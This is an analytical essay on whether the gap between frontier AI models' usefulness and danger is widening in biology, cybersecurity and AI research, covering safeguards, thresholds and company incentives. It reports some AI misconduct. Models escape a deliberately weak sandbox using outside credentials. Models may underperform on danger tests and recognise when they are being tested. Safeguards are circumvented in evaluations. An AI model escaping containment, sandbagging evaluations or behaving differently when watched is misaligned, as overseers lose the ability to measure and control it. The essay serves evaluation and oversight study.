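Both groups of users have the same model, so any difference in what they can do comes from the safeguards. Fable 5.2 blocks requests to write attacks or test a network's defences, along with most biology research, and an older Opus model answers them. In June, thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went to Opus 4.8. By November, Opus 5 was answering them, so a biologist using Fable got better answers partly because Anthropic had changed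 the model that handles blocked questions.

Physicists have hardly any of these problems. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity, one of them a calculation abandoned in 2003 as too laborious. The comparable result in biology came from Mythos 5.2, which developed a method for predicting the structure of the virus shells that carry gene therapies. The method got 28 of 34 shells right. Fable users may not be able to get the same help with biology.

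Usefulness and danger are hard to compare because developers usually test for danger with the safeguards off, while most evidence of usefulness comes from people using the released product. Most Fable users get roughly Opus 5's level of help with biology research, but Fable's danger status is that of Mythos 5.2. Comparing the two understates the gap for the underlying model and poorly reflects what the public can do, whether useful or dangerous.

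Changes in the safeguards can also look like changes in the model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, general users gained a good deal of research help at no extra risk of misuse, and the gap would have widened for them even if the model's abilities had stayed the same.

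The widely available version of OpenAI's Astra is also more restricted than the version OpenAI tested. It can review code for flaws but refuses to write even a demonstration attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI tested Astra without those safeguards when it found that the model had reached Critical.

This separation lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. By late 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort required varied. For certain requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. A determined attacker may be able to put in that effort, but most people who want harmful help will give up much sooner.

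Safeguards also don't restrict the company's own use of its models. Within days of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the system card to say that requests about developing frontier language models would also go to an Opus model. This limits what rivals can get from Fable, but Anthropic's researchers can still use the full model.

### Reasons the trend could be misleading

An apparent change in the gap could come from how companies measure and describe their models. Rewritten thresholds, for example, have shifted the comparison in both directions. Anthropic's stricter wording for novel weapons makes the gap in biology look wider. Anthropic also made its AI research threshold more demanding, and under the old junior-researcher test it might well have had to act months before November 2026. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for High in biology makes the gap look narrower.

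Since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, its policy has allowed more flexible responses when a model crosses a threshold, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic therefore has less reason to avoid admitting that a model has crossed one and may now admit it sooner, which would make the gap look narrower. thezvi adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time. Two findings made a year apart may therefore refer to different thresholds.

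Saturated tests mostly make the gap look too narrow, because they lead to precautions. But they can also hide increases in both usefulness and danger. Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more of the known flaws in Anthropic's test than Mythos 5.1 did. Mythos 5.1's score works out to about 78%, so the share of missed flaws fell from about 22% to 10%. An engineer at Mozilla said that the new model roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches of Firefox. Anthropic's test had too little room left to show a doubling, and the extra ability is useful to both defenders and attackers.

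OpenAI's danger scale has the same problem. Its top level is Critical, so the number of levels left in cybersecurity will stay at zero however much more dangerous the models become. thezvi suggests that OpenAI should perhaps add a higher level.

Evaluation awareness can make the gap look wider than it is. If a model recognises a danger test and does worse on purpose, its developer will underestimate the danger, while users still get its full ability in ordinary work. Models are showing more signs of recognising tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

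There is much less evidence that models deliberately underperform. AISI found in 2025 that models could do so when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so without being told. In 16 of 18 suspicious transcripts from Opus 5, the model had found a way to score more points but rejected it as cheating. Honest refusals like these can also lower a score, but they don't involve a hidden plan.

Awareness is a bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The drop could reflect a large improvement in behaviour, or it could mean that Mythos 5.2 more often realised it was being watched. The percentages alone can't distinguish the two.

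Companies' incentives mostly make the gap look wider. Research successes attract customers, so companies publish them eagerly, while playing down danger helps them avoid trouble with customers and regulators. A reputation for taking danger seriously can also be good for business, but a company that warns about its own product risks that trouble.

Anthropic's share sale shows how mixed these incentives can be. Observer reports that on November 10 the company set a price range valuing it at up to about $1.02 trillion, and disclosed in the same filing that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner traced how the wording changed. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had already happened. On November 10 it removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.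 Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down the danger a good deal, while its core business plan is for AI to help build better AI. If he's right, investors are paying for the same acceleration that the safety policy treats as a warning sign. A company in that position has reason to sound fast to investors and safe to everyone else. Securities law makes this harder by punishing companies that hide risks.

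The August risk report is better evidence of a bias, because an outsider, METR, saw both the public and private versions. Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have pictured a figure much further below the threshold of two.

### The trend in each field

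The strongest case for a widening gap is in biology. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, models went from suggesting an idea that scientists already had to designing proteins that worked in the laboratory, while no developer found that a model had reached its upper biology threshold. In Anthropic's own exercise, Mythos 5.2 saved experts much more time than Opus 5.5 had, but it wasn't a reliable substitute for their judgement. Teams had 16 hours to work on a research problem, and in one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were.

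This makes it fairly likely that the gap widened at the upper threshold for trained scientists, but it doesn't show the same for beginners and known weapons. AISI found that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten could do it with the internet alone, about one in three could do it with a model. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests that far fewer could carry out the protocol, but without a trial of newer models, it is unknown whether the gap widened or narrowed for beginners.

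Cybersecurity provides the strongest evidence that the gap narrowed. Models went from below High to Critical in seven months, and real intrusions support the finding. The main reason for doubt is that Anthropic concluded Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its own upper level for cyberattacks. The public version of that model scored about the same on Epoch's index as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's model may be better at attacks, or OpenAI's definition of Critical may be easier to meet. Either way, models in 2025 were far below this level, so the gap in cybersecurity narrowed a great deal, even if it hasn't quite closed.

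In AI research the gap was always small, and the situation changed less suddenly than the jump in November 2026 suggests. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not. The speed-up had been building for months, and the November jump came largely from a change in what the companies were willing to declare.

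These three histories fit poorly with a single trend, but they may be the same trend at different stages. On this view, general ability raises every dangerous skill, and the physical work in biology only delays the result. Opus 5's cyber skills improved without cyber training, which is some evidence for this. If the view is right, biology should follow cybersecurity once models get good enough at guiding people through laboratory work. If practical skill is the lasting obstacle, models could keep getting more useful to biologists for years without a matching rise in danger from beginners. A laboratory trial with 2026 models would help decide between these explanations more than another year of test scores would.
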